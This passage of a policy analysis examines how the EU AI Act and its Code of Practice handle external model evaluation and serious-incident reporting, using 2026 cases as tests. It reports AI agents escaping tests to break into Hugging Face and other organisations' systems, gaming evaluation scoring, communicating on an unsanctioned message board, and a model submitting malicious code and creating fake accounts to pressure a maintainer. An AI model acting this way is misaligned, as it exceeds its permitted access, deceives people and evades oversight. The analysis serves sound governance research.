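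METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is much better than silent redaction, but readers still cannot see the reasoning behind some conclusions. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which may be the most alarming finding in the report, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

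Anthropic had more power over an earlier and lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. The terms varied a lot in the space of five months:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had | The company's power over the text | What happened |
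|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | API access and information from OpenAI | Legal and communications staff had to approve it | METR's conclusions didn't change |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | API access for 10 business days | Anthropic could review and edit it | METR signed off on the final text |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact it | Minor changes and no redactions |
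| AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

METR's deepest investigation was also the one with the least publicly visible evidence. This is partly inevitable, because an evaluator with more access than a customer sees more confidential information.

Nothing in these four cases suggests that a company used its power to soften METR's conclusions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". A company may not keep to an informal understanding when the findings are very damaging, which is when an evaluator's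 right to publish matters most.

The best remedy would be to let the regulator read the material withheld from the public. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see METR's full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. The AI Office could more simply use its own powers to demand the private Risk Report and the redacted evidence from Anthropic, at least where they bear on the company's duties under the AI Act.

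### What companies say about their own practice

On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office could begin enforcement, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a statement on how its work fits the EU's rules. The statement lists several kinds of outside involvement: experts who test models through OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, collaboration with US and British government institutes, and work on third-party evaluation practices. It refers readers to the Frontier Governance Framework for how the company's practices align with the Code.

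The statement is too general to show whether OpenAI complies with Appendix 3.5. It doesn't name an evaluator for any model, state how long evaluators had for testing, or mention whether OpenAI has used either exception. OpenAI could have published a short table listing the evaluator, risk, access and testing time for each release without revealing anything dangerous. Members of the Red Teaming Network count as external evaluators under the Code only if they're independent and qualified.

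Anthropic was more specific in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does. It also thinks they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions resemble the Code's definition of independence, though the Code's definition doesn't explicitly mention equity.

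If Anthropic keeps to this, evaluators will get considerably more than the Code guarantees them. But the company set the terms itself and could presumably change them. Jurkovic and colleagues started their review before the announcement and didn't have the access it describes, though they expected different terms in future.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' practices with the Code's safety chapter in July 2025. This is a useful baseline, but it predates the duties taking effect, so it can't show whether the Code has changed those practices since. The most useful follow-up would score each company on a few simple facts, such as how many days its evaluators had and whether they could publish without its approval.

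### Whether a government institute counts

The Code doesn't directly specify whether government institutes, which OpenAI mentions, can serve as independent external evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test advanced models but are government bodies. The December 2024 draft named government bodies among the possible assessors. The final text requires only "qualified independent external evaluators", and nothing in its definition of independence excludes a public body.

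A government institute should usually qualify as an outside evaluator. It gets its budget from the state, so it passes the financial test more easily than a firm that needs the developer's fees. It may also have access to classified knowledge about nuclear or biological weapons that a private evaluator lacks. The Code doesn't require it to be in the EU.

A government institute may still be under pressure to treat a company leniently if the government wants the company's investment or hopes it will beat foreign rivals. The Code covers only dependence on the Signatory, so it would not apply to this kind of pressure. An institute that tests models by voluntary agreement could also lose its access if it upset the developer, as a charity could.

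Secrecy is probably the bigger practical problem. Governments often have good reasons to keep such work confidential, so the AI Office might receive only the company's description of what a British or American institute found. The Office could reduce this problem by agreeing with those institutes on how to share results, or by asking companies to use a second evaluator whose report it can read.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

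Money seems to be less of an obstacle than it was when the Code was being drafted, at least for METR. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

METR has been successful, but much depends on this one organisation. It works with developers and also gives technical assistance to the AI Office. This may help officials understand what good testing looks like, but it means the regulator and the companies rely on the same small group of experts. If those experts all overlook a problem, the regulator may miss it too.

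Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations in October, including Hugging Face. A large consultancy has an advantage over small specialists because it could easily afford to lose one AI company as an evaluation client. But it may also make money by helping businesses use the models it evaluates, so the AI Office should ask about that income as well as the evaluation fee.

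More staff won't solve everything, because the methods are still poor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make structured claims about safety that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too soon. The GPT-5.6 Sol results support this, since a well-resourced evaluator with good access couldn't tell whether the model's time horizon was 11 hours or more than 270 hours.

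This argument is a good reason to publish methods and evidence, so that other researchers can find the faults. It would be a mistake for companies to use it to put off outside evaluation until the science improves, because evaluators learn which methods fail by trying them on real models.

Deeper access also makes evaluators more attractive targets for hackers. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator with employee-like access to several developers would hold some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. The Code leaves each company to decide whether its evaluator's security is good enough.

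### The White House accord

American commitments may soon increase demand for the same experts. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In December, the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

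Unlike the Code, the accord covers Meta. An auditor could also examine a company's internal controls, whereas an evaluator under Appendix 3.5 only has to test a model. But the Code is backed by a binding law with fines, and its evaluation duty applies again to new models unless an exception applies.

According to Reuters, the accord's minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Companies will therefore have to choose auditors before they know exactly what those controls must achieve. If they all start looking in December, some may also compete for the evaluators that Signatories need for their next European releases.

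## The rules for reporting serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The duty to report begins once harm has happened, or once the provider has good reason to suspect that it has. Providers must report to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California has since adopted its own rule.

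Article 55 binds Signatories and other providers alike, but it doesn't specify what a report should contain or how many days count as "undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code specifies both for Signatories.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly:

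- someone's death, or serious damage to their health;
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious damage to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. For example, if a cyberattack cuts off a city's electricity for three days before engineers restore it, a company could argue that the disruption wasn't "irreversible" and didn't need to be reported. (Any deaths during the blackout would still count.) The item on fundamental rights, by contrast, is too broad, because it doesn't require the infringement to be serious. Read literally, it could cover a single unlawful use of one person's data. A model with hundreds of millions of users might cause such infringements every day, and no company is likely to report them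 all. Each company therefore has to decide for itself which incidents to report.

The word "system" also makes the scope of the reporting duty unclear. Article 55 is about models, but the definition of a serious incident is about AI systems. A model becomes part of an AI system when somebody adds an interface and other software, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The distinction usually makes no difference, since people use models through systems. It could matter if a thief copies a model's parameters from a server, because no AI system has malfunctioned. It could also matter for harm during testing, which became a practical issue in 2026. *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* isn't binding, but it supports a broad reading by referring to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

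### Finding incidents

A developer often can't see the harm its model causes. Suppose a software company builds an AI medical assistant on the developer's model, and a hospital uses it. The assistant recommends a dangerous dose, a nurse follows the advice, and the patient becomes ill. The developer may have processed the request, but it won't know about the illness unless somebody tells it. If the software company runs its own copy of the model using parameters the developer has published, the developer won't even have processed the request.

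Measure 9.1 therefore requires Signatories to look beyond their own records and review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also consider the Code's examples of ways to monitor a released model, such as incident reporting forms and privacy-preserving logs. Finally, they must help users, downstream businesses and other third parties report incidents to the company or the authorities by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available".

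Samwald and colleagues write in the Code's recitals that this work has to start before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information is often scattered and a company may have lost or overwritten some of it by the time it learns of an incident. Under Measure 9.4, companies must keep the information they gather for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. This doesn't require them to keep every user conversation with a model.

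### What goes into a report

Measure 9.2 lists nine items. The first report has to cover seven of them:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
7. what the company recommends that the authorities do.

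The remaining two can come later:

8. a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed;
9. patterns from the company's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

Companies report to the best of their knowledge and record what they don't yet know, so they must meet the first deadline even if their investigation is unfinished. The level of detail depends on how severe the incident was. The seventh item could be especially useful in an emergency. For example, a developer that discovers how criminals used its model against one hospital may be the first to realise that other hospitals have the same weakness.

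### The deadlines

Measure 9.3 sets a different deadline for each kind of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights (the parameters) | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

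A company has longer to report a death than a power cut, probably because it often takes time to establish what caused a death, while officials can still limit the damage from a spreading attack on infrastructure if they hear about it early. Three of the four deadlines match those in Article 73, the Act's separate reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Code's drafters added the five-day deadline for cybersecurity.

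The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The company must report if it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", even if it has no proof that the model caused the harm. Suppose its logs show that a criminal used the model to write a program, and a similar program later turns up in an attack. The company knows that its model was involved and has reasonable grounds to suspect that the model contributed to the breach, so it should report within five days and leave the remaining details for later reports.

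The company must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

Suppose criminals use a Signatory's model to break into a logistics company and steal its customer records. If the Signatory sends its first report on the last permitted day, the timeline looks like this:

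| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 February | The criminals steal the records |
| 1 March | The Signatory discovers that they used its model |
| 6 March | First report due, with items 1 to 7 |
| 3 April | First update due |
| 1 May | Second update due |
| 20 May | The Signatory resolves the incident, having closed the criminals' accounts, added a safeguard and reassessed the risk |
| 19 July | Final report due, with all nine items |

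A report would have been due by 11 March if someone had died because of the attack, and by 3 March if the attack had irreversibly disrupted a port.

The AI Office may not get a complete root cause analysis until 19 July, 140 days after the Signatory discovered its model's role. The four-weekly updates should shorten this wait, since they must include further information as it becomes available. But the Signatory decides what caused the incident and when the incident is resolved, and the updates stop once it is.

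The rules also make it difficult to check whether a company has reported on time. The nine items don't include the date on which the company became aware of its model's involvement. In the example, a report could give 20 February as the date of the theft without mentioning 1 March, and officials would have to ask when the reporting period began. The deadlines also apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Measure doesn't define.

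The March 2025 *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped numerical performance indicators from the whole Code and instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments". Accordingly, the final Commitment 9 sets firm deadlines for reporting incidents but no target for how many a company should detect.

### Cybersecurity breaches and the Act's definition

The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) does not list them separately. Some will qualify because they cause one of the four harms it does list. The theft of customer records in the example might involve an infringement of data protection law, and an attack that ruins a factory's machines seriously harms property. The theft of a model's parameters is much harder to fit under the four harms, because the resulting harm may not appear for months. It could still be extremely dangerous,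 since the thief can remove the model's safeguards and use it for anything.

A company could therefore argue that the five-day deadline covers only breaches that also cause one of the four harms. The Code's glossary supports this argument, since it gives the Act's definitions priority over any other interpretation. But the drafters can hardly have intended this reading, because companies would then rarely have to report the theft of parameters promptly, even though Measure 9.3 names it.

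The Code also requires readers to interpret it in light of its purpose and in accordance with the AI Office's guidance, which here seems to be the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the Commission clarified in these guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding. The better reading is that a Signatory must report a serious breach within five days, even if no one has yet suffered one of the four harms.

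The case is weaker against a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, because it never accepted the Code's deadlines. Even a Signatory might contest a fine by arguing that the AI Office can fine it only for breaking the Act, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity.

Commentators disagree about whether the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 was reportable. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The EU could settle the matter by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition in Article 3(49), though that would take new legislation.

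### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Suppose a model helps someone plan how to make a toxin, and the police arrest him before he makes any. Nobody has suffered harm, so the developer doesn't have to send the AI Office an incident report.

Signatories must still take near misses into account when they identify a model's risks. If a near miss probably means that the risks from one of their models are unacceptable, they must reassess their Framework without waiting for the annual review, and update it where necessary. They must also update the Model Report if the near miss seriously undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

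The AI Office could therefore learn about a near miss indirectly, from a revised Framework or Model Report, or from a later report on a serious incident, which may include data on near misses. But if the company thinks a near miss was unimportant, the Office may never learn of it.

Some events fall into both categories. If a model breaks into a water plant's control system and an operator disconnects the model before it changes anything, the event is a near miss for critical infrastructure, but it may also be a serious cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting deadline. Whether the company has to report it could depend on how the dispute about Article 3(49) is resolved.

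Requiring a separate report for every near miss could produce more reports than the AI Office has the staff to read. "Could have" is a loose test, and a company whose agents carry out millions of tasks might have thousands of cases that arguably meet it. But often only luck keeps a near miss from becoming a disaster, so these cases can reveal a dangerous weakness before anyone gets hurt. A sensible compromise would be a short summary every six months, with the number of near misses of each type and a description of the worst ones. Companies should already have most of this information, because they need it for their own risk assessments.

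The Code also counts near misses involving similar models from other developers. For example, if a Google model nearly caused a serious incident, Anthropic might have to reconsider its own Framework. But Anthropic would first have to learn of the near miss, and the Code doesn't require Google to tell Anthropic about it.

### The template and the rules for high-risk systems

The Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the template's fields follow the information required by Commitment 9. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) noted that the Commission wanted the template to promote consistent and transparent reporting. Consistent reports would help officials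 compare incidents across companies and notice, for example, that the same trick had defeated the safeguards of three models.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* remarks that one would expect the template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that it has none. The Commission's template for high-risk systems does have one. *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) also asks when the company detected the incident and when it realised that it had to report it. The AI Office could easily copy these questions, which would let it check whether companies had met the Code's deadlines.

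The template for high-risk systems is for the separate reporting duty in Article 73. Providers of these systems report to a national market surveillance authority, not to the AI Office. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on this duty, which explicitly excludes the reports that model providers owe under Article 55. The consultation ran until 7 November, and the Commission had apparently not published a final version by early December. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

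The draft guidance could still help model providers, because both duties rely on the definition in Article 3(49). Under the draft, for instance, an AI system can cause a serious incident indirectly, so the dangerous dose in the hospital example would count even though the nurse made the final decision. But the guidance was not written for model providers, so they can't be sure the AI Office would read the definition the same way.

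One event can also trigger both duties. If a recruitment tool discriminates because of a fault in the model behind it, the company that sells the tool may have to report to a national authority while the model's developer reports to the AI Office. One company may report what the other missed or left out, so the overlap is useful, but only if the two authorities compare reports.

### Who sees the reports

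The AI Office must treat incident reports as confidential under Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets and other sensitive information. The Code's rule on publishing summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports doesn't mention incident reports. Commitment 9 doesn't require the company to inform the victims, though other laws, such as data protection law, sometimes do.

Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank. A useful root cause analysis may describe exactly how an attacker got past the safeguards, and publishing it could help others repeat the attack. A company might also leave out embarrassing facts if it expected them to be published. To reassure companies further, the Code states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts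 whether the principle will hold in practice. The Code doesn't rule out the AI Office using a report as evidence against the company that sent it.

Secrecy means that other developers may repeat the same mistake. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, argues that current rules, including the EU's, don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent experts investigate them, or that the industry learns from them. It points out that the public heard about the incidents of 2026 from researchers, AI companies, the victims and government evaluators. It also notes that the EU doesn't require an independent external investigation. Under the Code, the company whose model was involved writes the root cause analysis itself.

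The AI Office could share lessons from incident reports without publishing them. Under Measure 2.1, Signatories must take into account relevant information from the AI Office when they identify risks. If the office sent them an anonymized warning about a new attack method, they would have to consider it. The Code doesn't require the office to send such warnings, but they would take little effort and make the reports much more valuable.

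### When the company classifies its own incidents

The most serious objection to these rules is that the company decides whether an incident has happened. It judges whether its model was involved, whether the harm was serious and whether a causal link is reasonably likely. These judgments can be difficult, and the company has an interest in resolving doubts in its own favour because a report invites questions from the regulator. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to be reportable, and suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty rather narrowly.

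The company doesn't have to tell anyone when it decides not to report an incident. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues more broadly that providers make important choices about what counts as safe, and that the law doesn't compel them to disclose these as choices. A decision not to report an incident is a good example. If the AI Office receives no reports from a company for a year, it can't tell whether nothing happened, the company failed to notice an incident, or the company found reasons not to report one.

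Giving the first decision to anyone other than the company would be hard. The company has the logs and usually understands its model best, and the AI Office can't examine every complaint about a chatbot. A company that hides an incident also risks a fine if the authorities find out, so the objection is weaker where outsiders have a realistic chance of discovering the incident and reporting it.

Anyone who knows of a direct reporting channel can use it to report a serious incident, and Signatories have to publicise the channels that exist. Under Article 89 of the Act, businesses that build on a model can formally complain that its provider has broken the rules. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority. Only the Commission can enforce model providers' duties, so the authority would have to pass the complaint on. Researchers and journalists can also publish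 what they find.

These routes work best when the harm is visible and people can connect it to a particular model. A family may know that a relative followed a chatbot's advice and died. The logistics company in the earlier example would know that somebody had stolen its data, but it probably couldn't tell whether the criminals had used an AI model, let alone which one. If a model copied its own parameters to an outside server, there might be no victim to complain, and probably only the developer's staff would know.

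For such cases, the AI Office's best tool is probably the company's own records. Signatories must record the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and provide those records when the AI Office asks. Incident reporting is a form of mitigation under the glossary, so this duty arguably covers decisions not to report. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It could use the same power to ask each Signatory for a list of events it investigated but didn't report, with a sentence or two on the reasons. Officials could then compare the lists and ask why one company had reported a type of breach that another had dismissed.

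## The agent incidents of 2026 and what the AI Office was told

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser. In 2026, agents being tested at several companies went beyond their tests and reached other organisations' computer systems. Three of these incidents tested the duty to report in practice. OpenAI reported one to the AI Office but not another, and it is unclear whether Anthropic formally reported the third.

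| | Hugging Face | RubyGems | Three outside organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| **What happened** | Agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models | Agents used a software registry and, according to outside researchers, tried to exploit a security flaw | A model gained unauthorised access |
| **When it happened** | July 2026 | May 2026 | Summer 2026 |
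| **When the company knew** | By the end of July | Unclear, but by mid-September | Unclear, but by late August |
| **Formal report to the AI Office** | Yes, by late August | None as of 18 September | Unclear |
| **Who made it public** | OpenAI, in July | Independent researchers, on 11 September | Anthropic, by late August |

None of the three incidents has clear dates for both the company's discovery and its report, so outsiders can only work out the latest day the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches could have expired.

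### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, as Bastians and Herbosch recount. OpenAI disclosed this publicly the same month. It also notified the AI Office, but the date is unclear. OpenAI must have known about the break-in by 31 July, so the five-day deadline for notifying the AI Office ended on 5 August at the latest. Euractiv had covered the notification by the last week of August, so it could have been on time or up to three weeks late.

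Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argued that the Act may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. One reason is the gap in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Another is that the break-in happened during a test, and the Act largely exempts research on models that aren't on the market yet.

OpenAI had good reason to report whatever the law required, because Hugging Face knew about the attack and the news was public, so staying silent would have gained OpenAI very little. We can therefore learn little from the case about how a company behaves when nobody outside it has noticed an incident.

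### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software packages. On 11 September, independent security researchers published an account of how OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May. They said the agents' actions included trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim about the flaw.

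A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal incident report. If the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI missed the deadline for reporting it, whether it noticed the incident in May or learned of it only from the researchers. In the first case, the report was due more than three months before the researchers published. In the second, the five-day deadline was 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article.

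Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes the missing report as one the Act required. The opening of Euractiv's article suggests the same, but the Act's severity threshold is too vague to settle whether a report was required. If the agents tried to exploit a flaw and failed, the incident was probably a near miss, which companies don't have to report separately. If they succeeded, it could have been very serious, because much other software depends on the packages in such a registry.

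The Code is poorly suited to this kind of uncertainty. When the harm is clear but the model's role is not, the company must report if a causal link is reasonably likely. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI agreed that its agents were involved, but not that they had done anything wrong. The Code has no equivalent rule for a company that knows its model was involved but isn't sure whether there was a breach, so the company can avoid reporting for as long as its own investigation fails to confirm one. A better rule would require a short first report whenever a credible outsider alleges a serious breach and the company can't rule it out within five days.

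OpenAI also filed no report on a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) puts what seems to be the same case, involving a wiki, below the Act's threshold. That is plausible, since taking over a website is a nuisance to its owner but hardly one of the grave harms in Article 3(49). Still, agents finding a way to talk to each other without permission is an important warning, whether or not the website suffers much damage.

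The Commission had already warned developers in early September to take incident reporting seriously. Euractiv suspected OpenAI of reading the reporting duty narrowly, because the only incident OpenAI had reported, the break-in at Hugging Face, appeared to be the most serious one known. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of what it called misalignment, in which its models had taken unexpected actions, and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Publishing such cases may help the public more than a confidential report would, but a blog post doesn't have to contain the items listed in Measure 9.2.

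### Anthropic, and the companies that followed

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The incident was public by late August, so a report under the five-day rule would have been due no later than the start of September.

Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, which may have included an incident report or may have been the company's public account with some extra detail. The difference matters because a formal report under the Code starts a series of compulsory updates, while a company that hands over documents voluntarily can choose what to include and when to stop.

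The Commission could clear this up by saying publicly whether a company has reported a known incident. Incident reports are confidential, but its spokesperson has confirmed that OpenAI hadn't filed one on RubyGems. Publishing only whether a report exists would reveal no trade secrets. It would also be fairer to companies that have reported, since outsiders currently can't distinguish them from those that haven't.

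Other developers soon had similar incidents. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, treating them as within the test's scope. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary by a Chinese legal analyst, also lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models that broke into outside systems during evaluations. The five-day deadline binds Google but not Meta, which hasn't signed the Code.

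### The warning signs and METR's investigation

OpenAI published its full technical report on Hugging Face on 26 August, more than a month after the incident. According to Huxiu, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards had misbehaved in several ways, including reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend), excessive persistence and unauthorised communication.

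Huxiu adds that, according to an investigation by safety experts, OpenAI's team had already noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let the training continue. The commentary argues that continuing the training fixed the behaviour permanently in the model's parameters. It also argues that OpenAI avoided the question of its own safety culture by calling the break-in a warning shot.

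The unusual communications appeared in May, the same month as the RubyGems incident, so OpenAI had at least two reasons to look harder at its agents about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether anyone at the company knew about both at the time. A company that runs thousands of agents also sees a lot of odd behaviour, most of which leads nowhere, so it is easy to judge OpenAI too harshly in hindsight.

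The reporting rules would not have brought the unusual communications to the AI Office's attention. Messages between agents inside a test harm nobody, so at that stage they were at most a near miss. OpenAI would have had to tell officials only if the messages seriously undermined its safety case for a model covered by the Code. The employees who saw them might have gone to the AI Office themselves, depending on how well whistleblowers were protected. A six-monthly summary of near misses would have covered May, but one due in July would probably have arrived too late to prevent the attack.

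METR's own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), also came out in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, not stealing the answers.

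The number of agents involved and their motive both affect what a good response would look like. Because hundreds took part, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as their training or the way OpenAI set up the test, than a rare fault in one agent. Storing the answers somewhere else could stop agents from stealing them, but agents that want to know how they are being graded may have a reason to misbehave in any test, including the evaluations that the Code relies on to show that a model is safe.

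METR's account was especially useful because the Code leaves root cause analysis to the company, which has an interest in finding a narrow cause that it can fix quickly. But the Code gave METR no right to the evidence it needed, so a company that expected an embarrassing conclusion could refuse access to outside investigators.

### When the evaluator finds the incident

In July, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. The institute published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said that no harm had resulted.

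In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI replayed the scenario and found that the model was no less likely to attack when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. An outside evaluator can run and publish this kind of follow-up without waiting for the developer to decide that it is worthwhile.

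*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, mentioned agents that had inserted malicious code and deceived people over the summer. She may have been referring to this case. The institute had no duty under the Code to report to the AI Office, because that duty applies only to Signatories. Since nobody suffered harm, Anthropic could reasonably have treated the incident as a near miss. The public learned the details because a government body chose to publish an account of its own test going wrong. A private evaluator might not have been able to publish such an account if its contract required the developer's approval.

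### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The companies' most important legal defence is that these incidents happened during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model at that stage.

The argument that it doesn't apply starts from three definitions, which Huxiu's commentary sets out:

- A general-purpose AI model does not include a model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market.
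- A provider is a company that places such a model on the market.
- Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use.

On this reading, a model that OpenAI has never released isn't legally a general-purpose AI model, and OpenAI isn't its provider. Article 55 applies only to providers, so it would impose no duty to report what the model does. Article 2(8) of the Act supports this reading by exempting research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

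Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gave Soares a more cautious version of this view. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment something enters the market, and thought that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties of providers of advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house.

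Several parts of the Act support the broader view. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Recital 97, which isn't binding, exempts models that a company uses purely internally, but only if that use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that breaks into other organisations' systems may well affect the rights of people whose data those systems hold.

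Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches a real company's computers is operating in such conditions, but the Act defines real-world testing as something a company sets out to do. OpenAI could therefore reply that it planned a test in a closed environment and that the agents went beyond it.

#### Why a released model might make the difference

The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a company places a model on the market. If a model already on sale in the EU takes part in a break-in, its developer can't rely on the exemption for that model, even if the break-in happened during an internal test.

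This could be decisive for the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Andrš, an "internal-only research model" had the "broadest confirmed role in the incident", which implies that other models had smaller roles. If one of those was already available to the public in the EU, OpenAI probably had a duty to report what that model did. If the duty depends on which models were involved, that would also fit Bastians and Herbosch's warning that future incidents may not be reportable. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined in September to comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

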